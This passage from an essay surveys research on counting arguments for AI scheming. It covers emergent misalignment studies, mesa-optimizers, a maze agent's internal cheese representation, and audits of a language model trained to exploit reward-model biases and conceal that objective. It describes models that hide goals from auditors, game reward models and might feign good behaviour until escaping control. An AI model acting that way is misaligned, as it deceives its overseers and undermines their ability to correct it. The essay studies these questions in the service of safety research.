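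The general solution fits the medical examples better, so the two solutions are not quite training-equivalent. A commenter on the post was puzzled that a cartoonishly evil model would be better at giving bad medical advice than an otherwise normal model. A member of the team suggested that the narrow model needs something like a gate that recognises medical questions, and that occasional failures of this gate greatly worsen its fit.

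A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose each answer is a single choice, and the general model gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 50%. The narrow model gives 60% for the 95% of questions it recognises as medical, but only 0.1% for the 5% it fails to recognise. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 57%, but so is its loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to each answer, and it is 0.83 for the narrow model and 0.69 for the general one.

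The commenter doubted that a language model would fail to recognise medical questions, and suggested that training finds a good simple policy sooner than a good complicated one. Another commenter pointed out that the bad advice came from a model given a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Learning that instruction, they suggested, may be easier than learning when to apply it. The discussion did not settle the question.

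The limit "only in medicine" resembles the saint's limit "only on this episode". If networks learn a behaviour more easily without a limit than with one, Carlsmith's worry that goals may not come with time limits looks more serious. But the comparison is loose, because a limit on subject matter isn't a limit on time, and the chat model probably already had a concept of harmful behaviour before the fine-tuning.

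### Whether the general solution is one solution

Calling one of the rivals "the general solution" assumes that models trained on different bad examples learn the same thing. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training examples, as measured inside the model before fine-tuning. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell with distance. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

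They also extracted the direction inside each model that best separated misaligned answers from ordinary ones. In the language model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

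*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its experiments found a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated fields, that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut general misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. These findings and the earlier ones could both be right, since the experiments used different data and a set of directions can be shared even when single directions aren't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

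Here too, the number of general solutions depends on what we count as the same solution. If we tell solutions apart by possible behaviour, two models that are harmful on different prompts have different solutions. But if both rely on the same internal directions, we could instead count one solution that has a stronger effect on some prompts than on others.

The preference for the general solution also varies with the model and the training:

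- Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that only 2 of 12 open models became generally misaligned consistently across seeds after training on insecure code. It happened late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often avoid it.
- Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment in up to 60% of answers, and another selection of 5% only 20%. The most influential examples differed from model to model.
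- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the size of the training steps changed over time while fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the data as well and was clearly less misaligned in general. They add that their runs may all have ended in the same solution.

There is probably no single number for how much training favors the general solution, because that depends on the model, the dataset and the length of training.

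### From a measurement to a weight

These measurements could replace equal weights in a count of goals with measured ones. All of Soligo and colleagues' tests favour the general solution, so it deserves more weight than the other, but they don't show how much more.

To get a ratio, we would need a rule that turns loss, size and robustness into probabilities. Suppose training worked like Bayesian updating, with each example multiplying the odds between two solutions by e<sup>d</sup>, where d is the difference in loss on that example. If the average difference were 0.01, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds by e<sup>60</sup>, or about 87 bits in favour of the solution with the lower loss. If it were 0.001, they would give about 9 bits. These differences are invented, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning follows this rule. Robustness to noise is a rough guide to volume in weight space, but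 turning it into a ratio of volumes raises the problems of scale that Scherlis and Belrose met.

A measured ratio between two solutions also leaves out all the others. Take the eight fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and suppose a model gives bad advice on health and either good or bad advice in each of the other seven. There are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, such models, and all of them fit examples that contain only health questions. Comparing the model that is bad in every field with the one that is bad only in health leaves the weights of the other 126 unmeasured. If each of these had a hundredth of the weight of the model that is bad in every field, together they would outweigh it by 1.26 to 1. We can't assume that they are negligible just because each one is unlikely, or that they dominate just because there are many.

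Some of the missing weights would be hard to obtain by the same method. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty can stop a model from learning tasks that differ a lot from its usual behaviour. Researchers also need to know how the rival solution behaves outside the training examples to train a model to have it. Soligo and colleagues knew that a narrow model should answer finance questions as the original did, so they could write suitable questions. To produce a model that gives bad medical advice only to protect a long-term goal, they would have to train it to reason about its own training and to act differently once it had escaped control. They would have to repeat this for every long-term goal, as with measuring volumes.

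## A planner with an objective written inside it

Soligo and colleagues could compare a narrow model with a general one because the two answered questions about finance differently. But a schemer acts like a training saint on every test it recognises, so telling them apart may require looking inside the network. That would be easiest if the network worked like a chess program, which contains a formula that scores each position.

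In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. When training produces a network that does this, they call the network's objective its mesa-objective. A plainer name is "written objective".

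Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. The cap still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from watching it. Here that could be the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

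Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are training-equivalent. But if the agent is a planner with one of these objectives written inside it, it already has one goal rather than the other before anyone shows it a blue door. The representation rule is attractive because it could tell these goals apart during training, when behaviour can't.

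### Indifference about causes

Written objectives could also protect the counting argument from the parody about networks that overfit. This defense relies on Michael Huemer's restriction on the principle of indifference, which is meant partly to deal with puzzles like Bertrand's chord.

Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) includes a puzzle about Sue, who drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If we spread probability evenly over the possible times, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But a trip that short requires an average speed above 66⅔ miles per hour, which covers two thirds of the possible speeds. If we spread probability evenly over speeds, the probability is therefore 2/3.

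Under Huemer's restriction, we should use speeds, because a car's speed explains how long a trip takes and is therefore more basic. The answer is then 2/3.

The choice also affects what we can learn from experience. Suppose an unknown process produces A or B each time, and it has produced A four times in a row. If every possible sequence of results was equally likely at the start, the probability of another A is still 1/2, so, as with the three-bit task, we learn nothing about new cases from past ones. If every proportion of As was equally likely instead, the probability is 5/6. Huemer wants a principled reason to prefer the second kind of distribution.

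*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* explains that the parody counts functions, which are behaviours, so a goal realist could use the restriction to reject the parody and keep the original argument.

Belrose later explained in an online comment that the essay's attack on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative". Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference outright can already dismiss the strict counting argument, whatever they think about goals. She and Pope included the attack because they thought combining goal realism with Huemer's restriction was the most plausible way to save the counting argument.

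Even if goals do cause behaviour, they are probably not the most basic explanation of it. Huemer counts causes as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later ones, and the features of an object's parts as more basic than the features of the whole. By these standards, a network's goal is less basic than its starting weights and training data, which come earlier and cause it, and less basic than its trained weights, which are the parts it arises from.

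Suppose a hundred starting points are equally likely, and training turns 97 of them into coin collectors, two into paperclip schemers and one into a staple schemer. Assigning equal probability to the three goals gives a 2/3 probability of a schemer, while counting starting points gives 3%. These numbers are invented and could just as well favour schemers, but under Huemer's rule we would use the starting points in either case.

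We don't yet know enough about how weights become goals to do this calculation, as a goal realist could point out. That is a reason to be unsure about the distribution over goals, but it doesn't make an even distribution correct.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that a written objective may have little to do with what a system ends up pursuing. Their example is a hospital system that plans operations. It generates N possible plans with a language model, uses a classifier trained to estimate the odds of a malpractice lawsuit to score each one, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This fits the 2019 definition, because the system searches through plans using an objective it explicitly represents.

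The system's behavior depends heavily on the language model's proposals. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, and the classifier rates this as less risky than any real surgery. The planner will then choose that plan whenever it is among the N proposals.

| Plans proposed for each decision (N) | Probability that the planner chooses cleaning |
|---|---|
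| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The written objective is the same in every row, but the system schedules sensible operations with ten proposals and stops operating with 100,000. These systems have one goal if we count by written objective, and more than one if we count by what they would do. Replacing the language model while keeping the classifier could also change what the system does, but replacing the classifier with another that ranked the proposals the same way wouldn't.

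Belrose and Pope use the example to answer the worry that more search makes a system more likely to scheme. They expect a large N to turn up plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as endless cleaning, but not to favour plans such as blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical plans would lead it to score blackmail especially well. The search is also limited to plans the language model proposes. If the model suggests blackmail once in a trillion plans, and the system considers 100,000 plans for each decision, blackmail will come up at most about once in ten million decisions, however well it would score.

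This is a good argument against reading a system's goal off a label. "Lawsuit risk" is the developers' name for the classifier's output, and a hospital that refused to operate might well face lawsuits. But the classifier scores the text of a plan, whereas Hubinger and colleagues meant networks that predict the outcomes of plans and look for a desired one. If the hospital system accurately predicted what would happen next and counted the lawsuits in its predictions, more search would bring its conduct closer to its written objective. It could then favor blackmail for the reason that worries people, which is that blackmail would prevent lawsuits, provided something in the system proposed it.

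Belrose and Pope accept that a real network wouldn't search by picking the best of N random samples. But they argue that any search would still use an internal score to select among internal computations, and that any other biases in the method would move the system's behaviour further from the score. That seems right for a crude score but less clear for a score applied to good predictions. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

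### Reading the same objective twice

Even when a system faithfully pursues its written objective, its goals can be hard to count, because the same objective can be written in many forms. Suppose one hospital planner stores the probability of a lawsuit and chooses the plan with the lowest number. Another stores the probability of no lawsuit and chooses the highest. A third stores the logarithm of the risk and chooses the lowest. Given the same proposals, all three always choose the same plan, although they store different numbers.

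A rule that separated these planners would count a new goal for every way of writing the same number. The natural fix is to count two written objectives as the same if they rank plans in the same order, but then we have to decide which plans to include. Two classifiers might agree on every plan in the training data and disagree about a plan that the language model will propose next year, or about one it would never propose. So we again have to choose between training behaviour, reachable behaviour and possible behaviour, this time for one component instead of the whole system. Looking inside does make the comparison cleaner, because it separates the classifier's beliefs and abilities from those of the rest of the planner.

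The opposite problem is that two AIs might be identical inside but have different goals. Suppose developers train a robot to collect gold coins, and other developers run the same training with chocolate coins wrapped in gold foil, which look identical through the robots' cameras. If both runs use the same random numbers and images, the two networks end up with the same weights, even though one robot spent its training pursuing gold and the other pursuing chocolate.

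If a goal depends only on what is inside the network, the robots have the same goal, perhaps "shiny yellow discs". According to externalists in the philosophy of mind, what a mental state is about can also depend on the surroundings, so the robots may have different goals that no one could tell apart by inspecting the weights. Belrose and Pope mention this possibility in a footnote, saying it isn't totally clear that goals depend on neural states alone.

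Externalism does less damage to the counting argument than this suggests. All the systems that one training run might produce share the same surroundings, so the saint and the schemers are affected alike and the ratio between them hardly changes. Externalism matters more when somebody moves a system to new surroundings. If the gold robot starts work in a room full of chocolate coins, we have to decide whether it has a new goal or still wants gold and is mistaken about the coins. A common approach in philosophy ties a symbol's meaning to the role it played in the environment where it evolved, which would mean the robot is mistaken. But this approach doesn't settle whether the agent from the red-door mazes wants doors or red things, because the doors and the red things were the same objects throughout its training.

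### Systems with no slot

All of this assumes that the system contains a written objective. In Carlsmith's clean picture, a goal slot holds that objective and directs a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. In the messy picture, the system may have no such slot.

He places people somewhere in between. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which suggests a planning ability that can serve different goals. But the same person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and an experienced bond trader may do better with instincts about the bond market than by reasoning through every trade, though those instincts would misfire in another market. Carlsmith expects that minds with limited resources and experience, including fairly advanced AIs, will keep some habits like these because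 they are quick and effective.

Belrose and Pope think that training will seldom produce a cleanly separate slot for a goal. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that fully separating the goal from the rest of a system is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal but might be useful for another. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. One commenter objected that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, yet organisms are very modular. Belrose answered that she had looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful. The commenter's example shows that training a system as a whole can still produce separate parts, but not that one of those parts would hold a goal.

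The representation rule could bias the count if only some systems have slots for an objective. Carlsmith suggests that schemers may need a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than saints. A model that is helpful in short conversations could get much of its reward from good habits. A schemer has to help because it calculates that helping will serve its goals later, and it has to be ready to stop. A list of written objectives might therefore include most of the schemers but leave out many well-behaved systems that have no objective written inside them, making schemers look common even if training rarely produced one.

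Carlsmith points to the same feature as a reason for doubt about scheming. A system might need much less explicit planning to do a task well than to do it in order to gain power. His example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to a variety of situations but is brittle in other ways, and it would have to be much more goal-directed to scheme.

### Pointing at concepts

A better way to use a system's insides is to tell goals apart by the concepts the system already has. Two goals are then the same if they direct the system's planning at the same concept in the same way. "Paperclips" and "bent-wire fasteners for paper" would usually be one goal, because both phrases express one concept. Goals about coiples would not count unless the system had some use for the concept. The twenty open questions about medals and tokens would no longer turn the coin goal into a million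 goals, because any one system has only one concept of a coin, with whatever borderline cases it includes.

Concepts seem to take fairly few parameters, which helps this proposal. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, estimates how many from the concepts large language models already have. Suppose at most 1% of a trillion parameters, or 10 billion, go to concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is conservative. Honesty could take more than the average if other concepts take less, but the division would have to be very lopsided for one concept to take up a large part of the network.

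A schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so schemers and saints both need parameters to represent the concept. They differ only in the parameters needed to point their planning at one concept or another. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter and it never had to represent honesty, it would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network. The actual saving is much smaller.

The proposal also reduces the number of possible schemer goals. If a system had 10,000 concepts and each could be a schemer's goal, schemer goals would outnumber a single saint by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 bits. With a concept for each of the roughly 500,000 words in an unabridged dictionary, the difference would be about 19 bits. Both figures are far below the 100 bits in Carlsmith's hypothetical ratio, though 10,000 was only his lower estimate of how many concepts a large model has.

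Counting every concept equally would still need a reason, and one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described a case that provides one. In it, a program begins with "The goal is" and then reads whatever random bits are in the next part of memory. The program is short because nobody has to specify the goal, and nearly all the goals it could end up with are things like aardvarks and abacuses instead of helpfulness. If the program can already scheme, it will do well in training with any of them.

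This reasoning depends heavily on the condition at the end. A system that wants abacuses before it can scheme will neglect the coins, and training will change its goal. The goal in the slot would be random only if the ability to scheme arrived first, or if something later scrambled the slot. The commenter agreed that the reasoning offers negligible evidence about systems that can't realistically scheme, and thought the agents trained on CoinRun were far from being able to.

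Concepts might also differ in how easy they are to point at. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the model stores "pleasure" at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at location 125,355. The first address takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. Suppose the saint's goal, the one developers want, is at location 12,634 and some schemer goals are among the first hundred. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, a schemer goal at location 100 would be about 126 times as likely as the saint's. As with coiples, though, a difference this small might hardly affect training. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, and there is no particular reason why a concept that takes more parameters to store should be harder to point at.

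The main weakness of counting by concepts is that concepts can differ between networks. Within one network, we can ask whether two goals point at the same concept, but the counting argument covers all the networks that training might produce. One network's concept of a coin might include medals when another's doesn't. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a yellow line differed in this way. To add up goals across networks, we would need a rule for when two concepts are the same.

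In his simple model, Hubinger avoids the problem by assuming that all the candidates have the same knowledge and planning procedure, so only their objectives differ. Under that assumption, counting by concepts gives a definite list. Carlsmith isn't sure the assumption is right, particularly if goal-directedness is messy, since a schemer's extra reasoning might take additional parameters.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

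Researchers have looked for a goal inside at least one real network, a maze agent small enough to study in detail. It is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese near the top right corner. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the routes to the cheese and to the corner.

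The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path, although only the number of steps determines how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several context-dependent goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

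They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

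The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one number in one channel to a large positive value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that number. This didn't work for every location, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either. The network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

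This is good evidence that something inside the network represents the cheese and influences where the agent goes. It is weaker evidence of a goal slot, because editing these channels may change where the agent takes the cheese to be without changing its goal. Similarly, telling a friend that his keys are in a different drawer changes where he looks without giving him a new goal. Another experiment fits this reading. Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze often had the same effect as if the network hadn't seen the cheese, but adding that difference didn't make the agent any keener on cheese.

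Looking inside the network doesn't make it any clearer how many goals it has. The 11 channels are redundant copies of roughly the same information, so they aren't 11 goals. The agent might have one goal for cheese and another for the corner, or a single rule that sends it to cheese when cheese looks close and to the corner otherwise. In some mazes it went to neither. Anyone listing the network's goals would have to choose between these descriptions, and Mini and colleagues' edits work equally well whichever one they choose.

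## A language model with a hidden objective

Mini and colleagues could not check their account of the maze agent's goals against a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, avoided this problem by choosing the goal themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), they trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked teams of auditors to find it.

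The goal involves reward models. To train a chat model, developers often collect people's ratings of its answers, train another network (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and reward the chat model according to the predictions. The reward model makes systematic errors, or biases, such as scoring an answer too highly because it flatters the user. A chat model that learns to exploit these biases gets high scores for answers people don't want.

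### Planting the objective

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 reward-model biases, which the documents attributed to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate, even for onion soup, and health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. The model then practised exploiting the biases. Finally, it learned to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

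The practice covered only 46 of the biases. The researchers held out five others by removing examples where any of them could have come up, so the model had read about these five but not practised them. That leaves one, probably the bias against answers that admit to flaws in training, which the model practised when it learned to hide its objective.

Researchers at Anthropic report on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread site that Marks and colleagues' model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often as training went on. One held-out bias was for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Nobody had rewarded the model for adding these rhymes, but it added them about 85% of the time in response to one request.

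*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. One successful method was to inspect the model's internal features, patterns of activity that researchers extract with a separate tool. Marks and colleagues also tried getting the model to write as someone other than the assistant. It revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when they asked it to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the Llama version after it had learned to hide its objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools also solved the challenge.

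The model hides its objective, but that doesn't make it a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. It learned to hide the objective because training rewarded doing so, and nothing in the objective requires it to gain power later. It is closer to the kind of system he describes as seeking reward on the episode.

### Three models that fit the practice

The objective could be a single goal, to please reward models, or some fifty separate habits. We can compare three imaginary models that behave identically on the practice examples:

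- A model with 46 habits adds chocolate to recipes, and so on, and has learned nothing else.
- A list-follower does everything the documents say reward models like, including the five held-out behaviours.
- A score-seeker wants high scores from reward models and uses whatever it learns about them.

| Rule | Goals among the three models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training behaviour | 1 | They differ only outside the practice examples |
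| Reachable behaviour | 1, 2 or 3 | A request for a poem separates the 46-habit model from the others, and news of another bias separates the other two |
| Possible behaviour | 3 | Somebody could always make both of those requests |
| Representation | 3, or no answer | The score-seeker may store a single goal, while the others may store none |
| Program | As many as there are programs or weight settings | Many programs could produce each model's behaviour |

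A model could pick up some of the held-out behaviours without the others, so there are more than three possibilities. The five behaviours allow 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, selections, all of which fit the practice examples. Counting each as a goal would replace one entry on Carlsmith's short list of non-schemers, "please the reward model", with 32.

The spread to held-out biases is good evidence against the model with 46 habits. But it doesn't distinguish the list-follower from the score-seeker, because the documents also described the held-out biases. To tell those two apart, we need to test a bias that wasn't in the documents.

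Researchers tested this by giving the models several news articles, one of which revealed something that reward models like, such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer used them. For comparison, they sometimes attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A score-seeker should respond more to the reward model's preferences than to someone else's. During training, this gap grew by 11 percentage points in Marks and colleagues' model. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So the first model was at least partly a score-seeker, while the Llama version looks more like a list-follower.

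The result also depended on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the better answers. Both methods made the model exploit the trained biases more. DPO also made it exploit the held-out biases more, but supervised fine-tuning made it exploit them less than it had after training on the documents alone.

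They suggest their filter may have missed some examples where the model could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. A model trained to copy these answers would learn not to exploit that bias. With DPO, neither answer in such a pair would use the held-out bias, but the preferred answer would still use more biases overall, so the model could learn to exploit biases in general. If they are right, a few missed examples helped determine whether the model learned something like one goal or something like a list of habits.

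### What the model says about itself

Before it learned to conceal its objective, the Llama model could explain some of its behaviour. When a user asked why it had also expressed a percentage as odds, and why it had ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries, it attributed both to biases in reward models. This shared explanation favours counting one goal rather than two.

But the model also denied having an internal rule about odds and described its behaviour as patterns from its training, which sounds more like a set of habits. It also cited the fictional Oxford study, so it may have been repeating the documents instead of reporting on itself. After concealment training, it said only that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities.

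The researchers made many of the training examples by telling the model to maximise its reward-model score and having it plan how to do so before answering. They then kept the answers and deleted the plans. One stated goal produced all these examples, but they contain only the behaviour, so a model could learn the behaviour from them without the goal.

### How researchers extract features

Looking inside the model might show whether its habits have a common cause. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Most of these numbers help represent several unrelated things, so researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate those things.

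A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network. It converts the list x into a much longer list f, in which almost every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, S(f) is a penalty that is larger when more of f is in use, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. Each position in f is a feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that make it active. A feature that is active only on texts about chess, for instance, probably represents chess.

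The Anthropic researchers used a related tool with 10 million features on Marks and colleagues' model. One feature represented the reward-model biases. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active in all 100 when they formatted these as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one without that format, a request for a poem about Paris. Five other features related to the biases were also much more active in conversations.

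They then suppressed these features to see whether the habits depended on them:

| Behaviour | Practised in training? | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

Three quite different habits became rarer when the researchers suppressed the same group of features, which is evidence that the habits share one goal, or at least one mechanism.

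Chocolate was different because the reward-model features contributed only weakly when the model, asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, answered "chocolate". Features for things like herbs contributed more, through connections that didn't involve the reward-model features. The researchers think training had also created a "hardwired" habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the habit wasn't strong enough to produce "chocolate" by itself.

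The model may therefore have had a general tendency to please reward models plus a separate chocolate habit. Counting either one goal or fifty habits would leave out this possibility. The suppression result also doesn't prove that the model wanted high scores. The suppressed features might store what it knows about the biases, and a model that only followed a list of biases would need that knowledge too. Editing the maze agent's cheese channels raised the same problem.

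The Llama version also had a feature that was active when the model exploited several of the biases, such as using unnecessary decimal points or recommending films. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of a common mechanism. But before this training, the same feature was active mostly on technical text, including chemistry. It may have become linked to the biases because it was also active on text about machine learning.

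### One feature or fifty

The number of features depends on how long the researchers make the list f. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with shapes that can be red, green or blue and circular, square or triangular. A small autoencoder could use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The penalty favours the nine features, even though the six are more basic.

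The same thing could happen with the hidden objective. Suppose a model has learned a strange habit for each of 50 topics, but sometimes discusses the topics without the habits. An autoencoder could use 51 features, one for each topic and one for exploiting a reward-model bias, with two active whenever the model exploits a bias. A larger autoencoder could use 100 features, one for each topic without its habit and one for each topic with it, with one active at a time. Someone looking for the goals of the same language model would find one goal with the first autoencoder and 50 habits with the second.

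Leask and colleagues found this kind of combination in real models. They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2, a small language model. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective and suggest trying several to see which suits the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns against treating the features from one autoencoder as the unique set.

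The size of the list is only partly a matter of convention, because some features in the larger autoencoders captured information the smaller ones had missed. To separate new features from finer versions of old ones, Leask and colleagues compared the direction of each feature in the larger autoencoder with those in the smaller one. They called a feature new if its highest similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for another model. They chose these cut-offs after exploring the data. As with distances between reward functions, the number of things counted as different depends partly on the cut-off.

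Splitting isn't inevitable either, since Anthropic's tool had 10 million features and one of them was still active in every conversation. The researchers acknowledge that two features could be parts of the same mechanism, so the sharing they found is a minimum. Suppressing features avoids some of this difficulty, because we can see whether several habits weaken together without deciding whether six related features are one.

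The result also depends on which text is analyzed. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post about the Llama version, reports 43 features that distinguish answers that hide the objective from answers that reveal it. The effect appears when the analysis covers only the assistant's responses and disappears when it averages over whole conversations. Some of the features came from the concealment training, while others reflect language patterns the original model already had.

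### Objectives in plain words

Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activity in words, instead of naming features one by one. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) presents one such method, the natural language autoencoder. One network writes a description of the activity, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Both networks get a higher reward when the rebuilt activity matches the original more closely.

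These descriptions wouldn't necessarily tell us whether a model has one goal or fifty habits. "Wants a high score from the reward model" and a list of fifty preferences might allow equally good reconstructions of the model's activations, and then the training reward wouldn't favour either. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model has read, and these don't become rarer with training. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the standard training recipe makes the descriptions more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also adds more unsupported details. A new version of the training limits the increase in unsupported details while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

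*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to counting objectives, because it trains an interpreter to list the instructions that a model is currently trying to follow. Earlier methods often recovered only a few of the instructions, merged separate ones, or added some that weren't there. It isn't always clear whether two instructions are separate. "Be brief and polite" could be one item or two, and an interpreter trained on lists will tend to divide instructions the way those lists do. Current instructions are easier to check than a lasting goal, because researchers can write the instructions themselves.

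Researchers also disagree about whether such an interpreter's descriptions reflect the model under study or information already in the interpreter, according to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). An interpreter trained on text about reward hacking might mention it whether or not the model under study has that goal.

### From planted goals to unplanned ones

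*AuditBench* tests auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questions a model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and another language model judges whether any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on one model that opposed AI regulation.

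The judge effectively applies a sameness rule to the guesses. One planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator sometimes saw reports of this enthusiasm but interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. For the reward-model objective, a judge would similarly have to decide whether "adds chocolate to recipes" is a correct answer, part of one, or a mistake.

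The successful human teams also had an advantage that other auditors may not have. Marks and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on the synthetic documents about the biases, so its training data included plenty of text about the objective it would help to find. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody planned wouldn't have documents describing it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. For each quirk, they adjusted training so that nearly all models showed it about equally often, but the models still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could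 reveal it. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

This is good evidence that success with one kind of planted goal may not carry over to another, though it is less clear which kind best represents unplanned goals. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities and make its reasoning look unnatural. When they reanalysed 19 of the models with planted quirks, one simple tool found the quirk more easily in models whose general abilities were closer to the original model's. More realistic training can hide a quirk, but keeping the model closer to the original can make the quirk easier to find.

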